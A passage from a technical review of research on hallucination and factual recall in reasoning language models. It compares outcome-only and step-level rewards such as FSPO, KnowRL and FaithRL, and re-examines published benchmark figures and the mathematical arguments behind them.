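Becker and colleagues also report a FActScore for each checkpoint. The score for the biographies rose from 34.7 to 72.4, but it counts a refusal as fully supported, so refusals account for about 46 of the final 72 points. When the model wrote a biography instead of refusing, the average score rose from about 34 to 49.

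These results don't show how the full pipeline affects a reasoning model, because Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a reasoning trace. However, Karouzos and colleagues report that its fine-tuning started from the Think model's fine-tuned checkpoint, which had already been trained on reasoning traces. Becker and colleagues give no score for the base model, so the effect of that fine-tuning is unknown.

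### How precision and overconfidence can both rise

Precision depends on all the answers a model gives, while the number of confident errors depends only on those above a threshold. Training can therefore raise both. An invented example with 100 questions:

| | Refused | Right | Wrong | Precision | Confident and right | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 19 | 1 |
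| After training | 40 | 36 | 24 | 60% | 34 | 6 |

After training, the model refuses many questions that it would have got wrong, so its precision rises from 40% to 60%. Training also makes it more confident in the answers it still gives. Six of its 40 confident answers are wrong, compared with one of 20 before. Someone who trusts only the confident answers therefore sees more errors, even though there are fewer errors overall.

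This could be what happened in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but neither study measured both quantities. The models also started from different base models and used different training data, and one gave short answers while the other wrote biographies. Perhaps Olmo 3 learned to refuse from its preference data and Tülu 3 did not. Running both tests on both sets of checkpoints would settle this.

### Olmo 3's RL-Zero models

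Olmo 3 also comes closest to a matched comparison between RL-only training and the full pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Zero models that started from the same base weights as the 7-billion-parameter Think model but received only RLVR. The developers also removed material from the RL-Zero training set that overlapped with the base model's later training data.

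Ettinger and colleagues report their main factual results for models of about 32 billion parameters, a size at which there is no RL-Zero model. On PopQA, Olmo 3.1 Think answered 30.9% of questions correctly, compared with 26.7% for DeepSeek's distilled 32B Qwen model and 28.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. The small difference between the two Qwen models is in the same direction as the one Yao and colleagues found on SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

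The most relevant published test of the RL-Zero models seems to be a study of answer diversity by Karouzos and colleagues. It included TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On their scale, 0 means that all 16 answers to a question had the same meaning. The base model scored 0.353 and RL-Zero-Math, which was trained on mathematics, scored 0.352. The Think model scored 0.119 after fine-tuning and 0.075 at the end of training. Confidence measured by agreement between answers would therefore probably be far higher for the Think model than for RL-Zero-Math.

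Agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to the truth on TruthfulQA. For every model, taking the most common of the 16 answers gave lower accuracy than a single answer made of the most probable tokens. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models settling on the misconception that each question was written to bring out. Questions about album dates are not designed this way, so the result may not apply to them.

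A closed-book test of the same models would still have two problems. First, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included reasoning traces in the later training of the base model, so the RL-Zero models had learned from traces even though they skipped the cold-start stage. Second, the RL-Zero models improved very little at reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues found that these models solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. If their factual accuracy did not change either, the reason might simply be that the training had little effect overall.

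## Rewarding only the final answer, and rewarding each reasoning step

Yao and colleagues attribute hallucination in reasoning models to missing stages of training, while Li and Ng attribute it to the reward. An *outcome-only reward* depends only on the final answer, so the model is not penalized for a false sentence in its reasoning trace if the answer is right. Li and Ng argue that this makes models hallucinate more. They support the claim with a comparison of released models and a mathematical argument, and they propose a training method that checks every sentence of the trace.

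### TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA

Li and Ng compared six reasoning models with chat models: R1 with DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and four of DeepSeek's distilled models with chat models of the same size. They used three tests:

- *TruthfulQA* has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model writes an answer, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judges whether it is truthful.
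- *HalluQA* has 450 questions in Chinese and uses GPT-4 as the judge.
- The question-answering part of *HaluEval* has 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers. The model has to say which one is correct.

The reasoning models did worse than their counterparts on all three. The table gives some of the scores as percentages of truthful or correct answers. Li and Ng also tested GPT-4o and o1 but did not count them among the six pairs.

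| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

By contrast, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on every test, by 3 to 8 points. OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models are related, so the comparison is loose, but it counts against a general rule that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucination.

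R1's scores on TruthfulQA and HaluEval are compatible with its lead over V3 on SimpleQA because the tests measure different abilities. SimpleQA tests whether a model can recall facts such as names and dates. TruthfulQA and HaluEval test whether it can avoid a false answer that is either a popular belief or a plausible wrong option. R1 could know more dates than V3 and still be more likely to reason its way to a misconception. TruthfulQA also counts noncommittal answers as truthful, which favours models that commit to an answer less often.

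These results conflict less with those of Yao and colleagues than the survey by Hu and colleagues suggests. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models are distilled, and both studies found a decline in distilled models. The studies disagree about R1 and perhaps QwQ-32B.

A model that picked one of HaluEval's two answers at random would score about 50%, so R1 did barely better than guessing, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at 11.6%, did far worse. A score that low means the model either strongly preferred the false answer or often failed to give a usable one. If it guessed at random whenever it did answer, about 77% of its responses must have contained no usable choice. Li and Ng required the final answer to appear between special markers, and they sampled every model at a temperature of 1.0, higher than the 0.6 that Yao and colleagues used for distilled models. Either setting could have caused failures.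 The distilled model could usually produce a gradable answer on school mathematics, where it scored 84.3%, but its 27-point deficit on HaluEval is still unlikely to mean 27 more false beliefs per hundred questions.

Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases by hand, all drawn from questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. R1's most common problem was a mistake in the reasoning. The second most common was correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, which Yao and colleagues call a think-answer mismatch. In other cases R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one.

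This selection left out every question that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so the sample could not show reasoning preventing an error. It also provides little evidence about the effect of the reward, because a long trace that ends in a wrong answer usually contains an earlier wrong step, however the developers trained the model.

### Noise, exploration and confident errors

Li and Ng's mathematical argument assumes a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and let v be the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more likely. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a single sampled answer produces the update v with probability p and no update with probability 1 − p. The variance of the update is

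p(1 − p)|v|²

Li and Ng describe this variance as extremely high when p is small. It is actually low. With |v| = 1, it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. What grows is the spread relative to the average update:

√(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p) / p)

This ratio is 1 at p = 0.5, 3 at p = 0.1 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Li and Ng make the same point in their proof by comparing the variance with the mean. Learning from hard questions is therefore noisy, and developers need many samples to see a clear signal. At p = 0.01, averaging 100 samples reduces the ratio to about 1.

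Noise slows learning but doesn't favour false statements, because the average update still moves the model towards the right answer. Under GRPO, noise mostly results in no update. If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being right (p = 0.01), all eight answers in a group will be wrong about 92% of the time (0.99⁸), and an outcome-only reward then leaves the model unchanged. This seems unlikely to make a model hallucinate more than it did before training.

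Li and Ng's argument about exploration starts from the same difficulty. If right answers are rare, a model has to keep trying different ones to find them. The spread of its answers is its *entropy*,

H = −Σ π(y) ln π(y)

where π(y) is the probability of answer y. Li and Ng show that if every untried answer keeps at least some small probability ε, the entropy cannot fall below a certain minimum. A model that spreads its probability over many answers will then give many false ones.

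This describes what a model would need to do to learn well. It doesn't show that training makes models do it, because an outcome-only reward does nothing to keep the probability of untried answers above ε. Karouzos and colleagues' results for Olmo 3 suggest that training doesn't have this effect, since answers to TruthfulQA were no more varied after reinforcement learning than before.

The mathematics is soundest for the case described earlier, in which a model always gives the same wrong answer and training never corrects it. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, although they note in their proof that it is strictly a minimum, surrounded by a broad plateau where the reward is almost zero and a model can stay indefinitely. But the model must already have been certain of the wrong answer, so this only explains why an error survives training, not how training would create one.

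Even together, the arguments don't predict a higher overall rate of hallucination. Exploration can make answers too varied on some questions and confident errors can make them too uniform on others, but the theory doesn't specify how often either happens.

The arguments also apply only to questions in the training data. Developers mostly use RLVR on mathematics and code, but Li and Ng tested models on misconceptions and general knowledge. Any effect on those subjects would have to spread through the shared weights, and the theorems do not cover that spread.

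The distilled models fit the explanation worst, because DeepSeek applied no RLVR to them. R1 scored 8 points below V3 on TruthfulQA, while its 7B Qwen student scored 30 points below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student may have picked up behavior that R1 acquired from outcome-only rewards, but that wouldn't explain why its deficit was so much larger. Some of the gap may come from its starting model, which was a specialized math model rather than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

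### FSPO on a three-sentence trace

Li and Ng's remedy is called *Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization* (FSPO). It needs questions that come with evidence, such as passages from Wikipedia. An automatic checker called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the trace with the evidence. The sentence scores +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward for a response with N sentences is

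R = R_answer + (1/N) Σ R_sentence

where R_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. FSPO turns these totals into advantages as GRPO does. It then reverses the sign of the advantage for any sentence whose score disagrees with it. True sentences in a bad response become more likely, and false sentences in a good response become less likely.

Suppose a model is asked which country the composer of *The Planets* came from and answers Sweden, when the correct answer is England. The wrong answer earns 0, and the response's three sentences score 0, 1 and −1, which average 0, so the total reward is 0. If the group's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the response's advantage is −1.

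| Sentence in the trace | Score | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, let me think about this. | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Gustav Holst composed *The Planets*. | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Holst came from Sweden. | −1 | −1 | −1 |

GRPO would have made all three sentences less likely, including the true one about the composer, which FSPO makes more likely. If another response contained the same false sentence about Sweden but still reached the right answer, with an advantage of +1, FSPO would change that sentence's advantage to −1.

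The sentence scores can also provide a signal when every final answer in a group is wrong, but only if the responses' total rewards differ. If the totals are all the same, every advantage is 0, and changing its sign has no effect. So Li and Ng aren't quite right that, when every answer is wrong, the gradient is strictly non-zero whenever the evidence supports or contradicts a sentence.

A larger gap is that the checker can only detect errors about things the evidence mentions. Suppose a response gives the right country but adds an invented story about Holst's childhood, which the passages neither support nor contradict. The story scores 0, so it keeps the response's positive advantage and becomes more likely.

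### FSPO's results and a later repeat

Li and Ng trained three models with FSPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts from several passages. For the mathematics problems, they rewarded only the final answer. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
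|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 to 58.4 | 48.0 to 83.0 | 39.5 to 52.0 | 35.7 to 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 to 54.0 | 38.4 to 64.7 | 32.0 to 50.0 | 51.6 to 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 to 41.1 | 36.7 to 67.1 | 12.2 to 42.0 | 33.1 to 68.3 |

These gains are large, and they are measured against the starting models. Of the three factual tests, the two Qwen models improved most on HaluEval, whose question-answering part is based on HotpotQA. FSPO's training data also came partly from HotpotQA, so some of the improvement may reflect practice on that type of question, or even on some of the same questions. Scores also rose on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, which have no such connection to HotpotQA.

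In Li and Ng's ablations with the Qwen base model, FSPO did better on MATH-500 and HaluEval than both plain GRPO and a version that used the full reward without the sign change. The sign change therefore seems to help, and it also improved results with another reinforcement learning algorithm, Reinforce++. HaluEval accuracy stopped improving beyond 2,000 factual training questions, and with 8,000 the model got worse at mathematics.

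Showing that GRPO is harmful requires comparing a model before and after training with an outcome-only reward; it isn't enough to show that another method beats GRPO. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, using a setup modelled on Li and Ng's.

| Training | MATH-500 | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 48.0 | 18.5 | 9.1 |
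| GRPO | 73.4 | 51.1 | 19.6 | 9.7 |
| FSPO | 72.0 | 54.3 | 18.7 | 10.9 |

GRPO made the model much better at mathematics and no worse on any of the factual tests. FSPO added only 3 points on HaluEval and lost 1 on TruthfulQA, which is probably noise. This is the most direct test of Li and Ng's claim on their own benchmarks, and the results contradict the claim. The experiment isn't decisive, because the training data included HotpotQA questions, and rewarding right answers to those could have offset any harm from training on mathematics.

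The same study gives a reason to check individual steps, whatever one thinks of the reward. The researchers collected wrong answers that two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models gave to 2,500 problems from a dataset also used for mathematical training. A larger model located the faulty step in each trace and, if the step stated a false fact, rewrote it as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model answered that question correctly. It had apparently learned the fact but got it wrong in the middle of a long argument. The result may not carry over to obscure names and dates, which a model often hasn't learned at all.

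If the model already has the knowledge, a checker may not need outside evidence. Xiaomeng Hu and colleagues therefore compared each step with the other traces sampled for the same question, giving more weight to traces with correct answers. On HaluEval, this method scored 52.4%, between the scores for GRPO and FSPO.

### KnowRL

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, start from the same complaint about outcome-only rewards, but they test on SimpleQA, where the model has to answer from memory. Their reward has three parts:

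- a format reward of +1 or −1
- an answer reward of +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer
- a fact reward between 0 and 1, equal to the share of factual claims in the trace that a knowledge base supports

Their main result is that the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 57.7% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They also trained versions with parts of the reward missing. Each test had 300 questions, and the share of right answers below is calculated from the other two shares.

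| Reward | SimpleQA: right | wrong | refused | Chinese SimpleQA: right | wrong | refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.7 | 78.0 | 20.3 | 6.0 | 68.3 | 25.7 |
| Format only | 2.0 | 74.0 | 24.0 | 5.7 | 74.3 | 20.0 |
| Format and facts | 2.0 | 80.7 | 17.3 | 7.3 | 75.3 | 17.3 |
| Format and answer | 2.0 | 60.7 | 37.3 | 4.0 | 41.0 | 55.0 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 1.7 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 6.7 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
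| All three, but −1 for refusing | 1.0 | 78.7 | 20.3 | 7.0 | 84.3 | 8.7 |

The model answered five SimpleQA questions correctly both before and after training, so all of the improvement came from refusing questions it would otherwise have got wrong. That benefits users, but the fact reward contributed little to it. Without the answer reward, training with the fact reward left the model with slightly more wrong answers than before. Adding the fact reward to the other two lowered the SimpleQA error rate by 3 points, or nine questions, which is within the noise, and raised the error rate on the Chinese questions by 17 points.

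The whole gain disappeared when the penalty for refusing equaled the penalty for a wrong answer, even though the model still received the fact reward for every trace. The reward sizes help explain this. Refusing normally earns two points more than answering wrongly, whereas a trace full of supported facts earns at most one point more than a trace with none.

The fact reward may have helped with reasoning. The version with only format and fact rewards scored 47.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 40.9% before training. Ren and colleagues describe the overall method as teaching a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The model became more cautious, but its precision on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%, so it was not much better at choosing which questions to answer.

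### Two methods named FaithRL

Two groups published methods called FaithRL in 2026. Both methods give the model documents with each question and check whether its reasoning is *faithful*, meaning supported by those documents. Faithfulness is a different ability from recalling facts, since a model that recalls facts poorly can still be faithful to a document.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, object that FSPO and KnowRL reward any true sentence, even an irrelevant one. Their checker accepts a step only if it relies on evidence needed for the answer. The update reinforces only the accepted steps when a response has a positive advantage, and penalises only the rejected steps when the advantage is negative. In the example above, it would therefore neither penalise nor reinforce the sentence about Holst.

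They also changed the reward for the final answer. If the starting model gets a share x of questions right and a share y wrong, a right answer scores y, a needless refusal scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −x. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, got 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong on MuSiQue, one of their tests, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the model's chance of being right is above 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163), or about 78%.

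Gui and colleagues trained on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and counted a refusal as correct when the documents lacked the answer. The table gives averages over three tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: right | wrong | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 | 62.3 | 30.4 |
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 | 80.7 | 16.1 |
| FSPO | 66.0 | 18.3 | 73.0 | 11.8 |
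| KnowRL | 75.8 | 20.1 | 78.7 | 17.7 |
| FaithRL | 82.4 | 7.3 | 84.3 | 9.8 |

Plain GRPO again reduced the number of wrong answers, nearly halving it for Llama. The share of supported steps in Qwen's traces stayed at roughly half under GRPO, whereas FaithRL raised it from 51.4% to 82.5%. So in this experiment, outcome-only rewards made the reasoning neither more nor less faithful. FSPO and KnowRL left Qwen with more wrong answers than before training. A competing group reran both methods on a different task, so these results may understate what either can do.

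An ablation on Qwen tested the answer reward and the step check separately. Changing only the answer reward cut wrong answers from GRPO's 14.4% to 8.8%, but right answers also fell by 3 points. Adding only the step check cut wrong answers to 12.0% and lowered right answers by 5 points. With both, wrong answers fell to 7.3% and right answers returned almost to GRPO's level. The step check recovered lost accuracy, which refusals don't do, but most of the fall in wrong answers came from the answer reward.

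Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, designed the other FaithRL for small reasoning models. Like Li and Ng, they check each sentence with HHEM-2.1. When a sentence fails, they cut the trace just before it and have the model continue from there. The original and new continuations share the same beginning, so comparing their rewards shows which continuation was better. If the final answer is right, each sentence also earns +1 if it is supported and −1 if it is not. If the answer is wrong, the whole trace earns −1.

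A model rewarded for supported sentences can collect rewards by repeating safe statements from the document. Nie and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for a sentence that closely resembled an earlier one and added a penalty for repeated phrases.

In the next table, "supported" is the percentage of final answers that the document supports, according to a language model. F1 measures how much the answer's words overlap with those in the reference answer. Both are averages over five tests.

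| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: supported | F1 | Qwen3-1.7B: supported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| GRPO | 77.3 | 38.7 | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| FSPO | 69.5 | 54.2 | 90.2 | 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |

The result for Qwen3-1.7B supports Li and Ng. After outcome-only training, its answers matched the references about as well as before, but the share supported by the documents fell by 8 points. The distilled model's answers matched the references less well, as measured by F1, but the documents supported more of them. It is odd that rewarding right answers lowered F1, so the GRPO run may have gone badly.

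Nie and colleagues report that GRPO made the distilled model's traces less faithful during training, while its answers became more faithful. Their measure counts a trace as faithful only if every sentence passes, which makes it very sensitive to length. If each sentence has a 95% chance of passing, about 36% of 20-sentence traces pass, but only 13% of 40-sentence traces. A model that merely wrote longer traces would therefore look less faithful. FaithRL's improvement doesn't depend on this measure. In traces that led to right answers, the distilled model's share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% with FaithRL.

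The researchers also tested whether unsupported sentences matter when the answer is right. For each case, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions based on such sentences, and kept the one that caused the most errors. The distilled model gave unsupported answers to 59% of the questions they kept, a rate inflated by that selection. The result still suggests that some right answers rested on a misreading that would cause errors on other questions.

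Scoring sentences was again less effective than another part of the method, the cut-and-continue step. Without that step, the distilled model's share of supported answers dropped from 79.8% to 67.2%, almost the level before training, though its F1 score of 54.3 was still well above the original 44.9. Removing the penalty for repeated phrases lowered F1 about as much.

### Long answers and retrieved evidence

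Automatic fact-checking is also possible for answers of several paragraphs, which have no single correct answer to match. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that R1 and other reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary models in long answers. Across six tests, R1's hallucination rate averaged 10 percentage points higher than V3's. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code does not train models to be factually accurate, which is a weaker claim than Li and Ng's.

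A model rewarded only for accuracy can score well by giving very short answers, which contain few errors. Earlier methods ran into this problem, so Chen and colleagues rewarded precision, detail and relevance together. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that the trained model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower on average, and that its answers were 23% more detailed and no less helpful. Unlike KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA, this improvement can't come from saying less. It shows that reinforcement learning can make long answers more accurate when the reward measures accuracy, but not that the outcome-only reward had made them inaccurate.

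Better evidence on the cause comes from *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which describes training one model with both kinds of reward. The model retrieves medical evidence before answering. Its developers first fine-tuned it on examples chosen for faithfulness. Outcome-only reinforcement learning then improved the correctness of its answers by 0.60 points but lowered their factual support by 0.43. Faithfulness fell steadily during training as accuracy rose, because the model increasingly answered from memory instead of from the evidence it had retrieved. With a reward for faithfulness added, factual support was 4.55 instead of 2.82, and correctness was almost identical (4.35 against 4.38).

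This is the clearest case of the harm that Li and Ng describe, and it fits the drop in Qwen3-1.7B's supported answers. In both cases the model was given evidence and became less faithful to it. That can happen without any loss of knowledge, and a model that relies more on its memory might even do well on a closed-book test. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for closed-book questions, which would train the same fine-tuned model with RLVR on mathematics twice, once with an outcome-only reward and once with a check on its factual claims. KnowRL's ablation comes closest, but every version of its answer reward also scored refusals.

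## Reasoning as a way to recall stored facts

A reasoning trace can help a model answer even a question that needs no reasoning, such as who wrote a certain book. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in three models that can answer with or without a trace: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights, and therefore the same stored facts, in both modes, so a difference in accuracy comes from how it uses those facts. The questions were the 1,000 in SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

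The researchers sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 5 right answers among 100, pass@1 is 0.05, which is ordinary accuracy, and pass@10 is about 0.42.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and the advantage often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. The growing advantage suggests that reasoning does more than help a model choose among answers that it already gave fairly often. If that were all it did, the advantage should shrink as k grows, because the model would eventually give the right answer without reasoning.

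The gain doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and the gain was no larger on the questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. Few questions had those labels, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

### Filler text and recalled facts

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a reasoning trace gives it more computation before it answers, whatever words the trace contains. To test whether the extra computation alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. With the repeated phrase, accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%.

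Full reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, on slightly smaller sets of questions. Meaningless text produced roughly three quarters of the accuracy gain on SimpleQA Verified, and a larger share on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so better training for the reasoning mode doesn't explain all of the gain. On SimpleQA Verified, more filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, but results got steadily worse from about 4,000.

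This makes flaw repetition look a little less harmful, because a model that keeps restating a question may still benefit from the extra computation, provided it stops and answers.

The content of a trace matters too. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to extract the facts from each trace, leaving out those that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then had Gemini-2.5-Flash answer again with the list of facts. The list helped more than filler of the same length, even with reasoning switched off. On EntityQuestions, using the list worked as well as full reasoning and took much less computation.

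One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. The model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but answered correctly when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly when it received the list without the statement naming the tenth king. The filter still allowed facts that mentioned the answer in another context, which could have served as hints. When a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less, but still clearly more than filler.

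The researchers attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to recalled facts, which is hard to reconcile with how much of the gain in accuracy came from filler. The discrepancy may arise partly because their summary measure gives more weight to large values of k. For someone who asks a question once (k = 1), the extra computation may matter more than the recalled facts.

### False facts in the trace

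If recalled facts help a model find the answer, false ones could lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check each recalled fact. They reviewed 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, though with so few reviewed, the error rate could still be up to about 14%.

On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces without a false fact ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. These results show only a correlation, because the researchers observed the false facts and did not insert them. An obscure subject could cause both the false facts and the wrong answer.

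To allow for this, they compared traces with false facts to clean traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the share of right answers among traces with false facts against the share among clean traces. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. A slope of 1 would mean no difference if the line also passed through zero. They conclude that false facts are associated with wrong answers even when the question is the same.

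The slopes are weaker evidence than they look. Each share is an estimate, sometimes from as few as ten traces, and noise in the clean-trace shares tends to flatten a fitted line. False facts and wrong answers could also have a common cause within a question, since a model that settles early on the wrong person will probably recall false facts to support that choice and then give the wrong name.

Another of their results suggests that a false fact in the trace has only a modest effect on accuracy for a given question. Choosing only traces that recalled facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring the facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, requiring correct facts added 1.4 points. If half the traces contained a false fact, these gains would correspond to an average gap of only 2 to 3 points between traces with and without one for the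 same question. Most of the 15-point and 39-point gaps would then come from some questions being harder than others. Step-level rewards such as FSPO's could still be worthwhile, but this is a reason to expect small gains from them on short factual questions.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

The filler experiment works only if the model has already stored the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this is true. They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles and ran it on 13 models.

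A fact counted as *encoded* if the model could reproduce it in its original context. The model received the article's text up to the missing name or date and either completed the sentence or answered a question about it, without reasoning. A fact counted as *known* if the model also answered four questions without that context. Two asked for the object of the sentence, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked the reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. For each task, more than half of the gradable responses had to be correct.

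The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it.

The difference between encoding and recall was clearest for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Reasoning added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones.

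With reasoning, the models trained to do it could produce 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This gap is consistent with reasoning mainly helping models find facts they have stored. If it mainly improved their guesses, the gap would be smaller.

The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it would on an ordinary test. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The context may also help the model guess, since a hundred words about a band can hint at its home town, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

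Storage was a much bigger problem for small models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. Most of the distilled and RL-only models that Yao and colleagues tested have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so better recall may help them less than it helps GPT-5.

### Instruct and reasoning models on PopQA

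Switching reasoning on and off shows how a reasoning trace affects recall, but not how training does. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight pairs of released models. Each pair had an *instruct* version (an ordinary chat model) and a reasoning version. Each model answered 5,000 PopQA questions three times, and the researchers scored its most common answer to each.

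They used several prompts, including a direct one for the answer alone and a structured one that had the model identify the type of fact, recall relevant information and then answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the instruct model first. The gaps are recalculated from the accuracies because some of the printed gaps don't match them.

| Pair | Direct prompt | Gap | Structured prompt | Gap |
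|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.2, 38.6 | 13.4 | 31.0, 37.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.5, 23.7 | 3.2 | 26.2, 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23.1, 28.8 | 5.7 | 30.2, 31.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.9, 49.4 | 6.5 | 54.1, 56.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 43.0, 51.3 | 8.3 | 56.9, 56.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.9, 42.9 | 0.0 | 56.5, 56.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.7, 58.0 | 7.3 | 56.6, 65.2 | 8.6 |
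| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.7, 59.7 | 9.0 | 64.9, 68.2 | 3.3 |

With the direct prompt, seven of the eight reasoning models did better. The 13.4-point gap for Qwen2.5-32B is doubtful because another table in the paper gives the instruct model's score as 30.2%, which would make the gap 8.4 points.

The direct prompt also favours reasoning models, because it stops an instruct model from writing anything before its answer, while a reasoning model still writes its trace. When the structured prompt lets both write first, the gap is 1 point or less in four pairs. V3 and R1 score the same. The instruct models must therefore have stored many of the facts they missed with the direct prompt, so much of R1's advantage on such questions may come from writing before it answers.

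Kimi-K2 is the main exception. Its gap grows slightly with the structured prompt, although Zhang and colleagues write that the gap consistently narrows. Its reasoning training may have helped in some way beyond giving the model room to write, but the two versions could differ in other ways. The researchers say that comparing released models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The pattern was stronger on MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test on the meaning of medical codes. R1's lead over V3 fell from 23.7 points with the direct prompt to 7.5 with the structured one. Unlike with most trivia questions, a model can approach a code such as 57.95 in steps, first recalling that the codes beginning with 57 cover operations on the bladder.

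### Reinforcement learning on rare facts

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to test whether practice at recalling some facts would help a model recall others that it had stored but couldn't retrieve.

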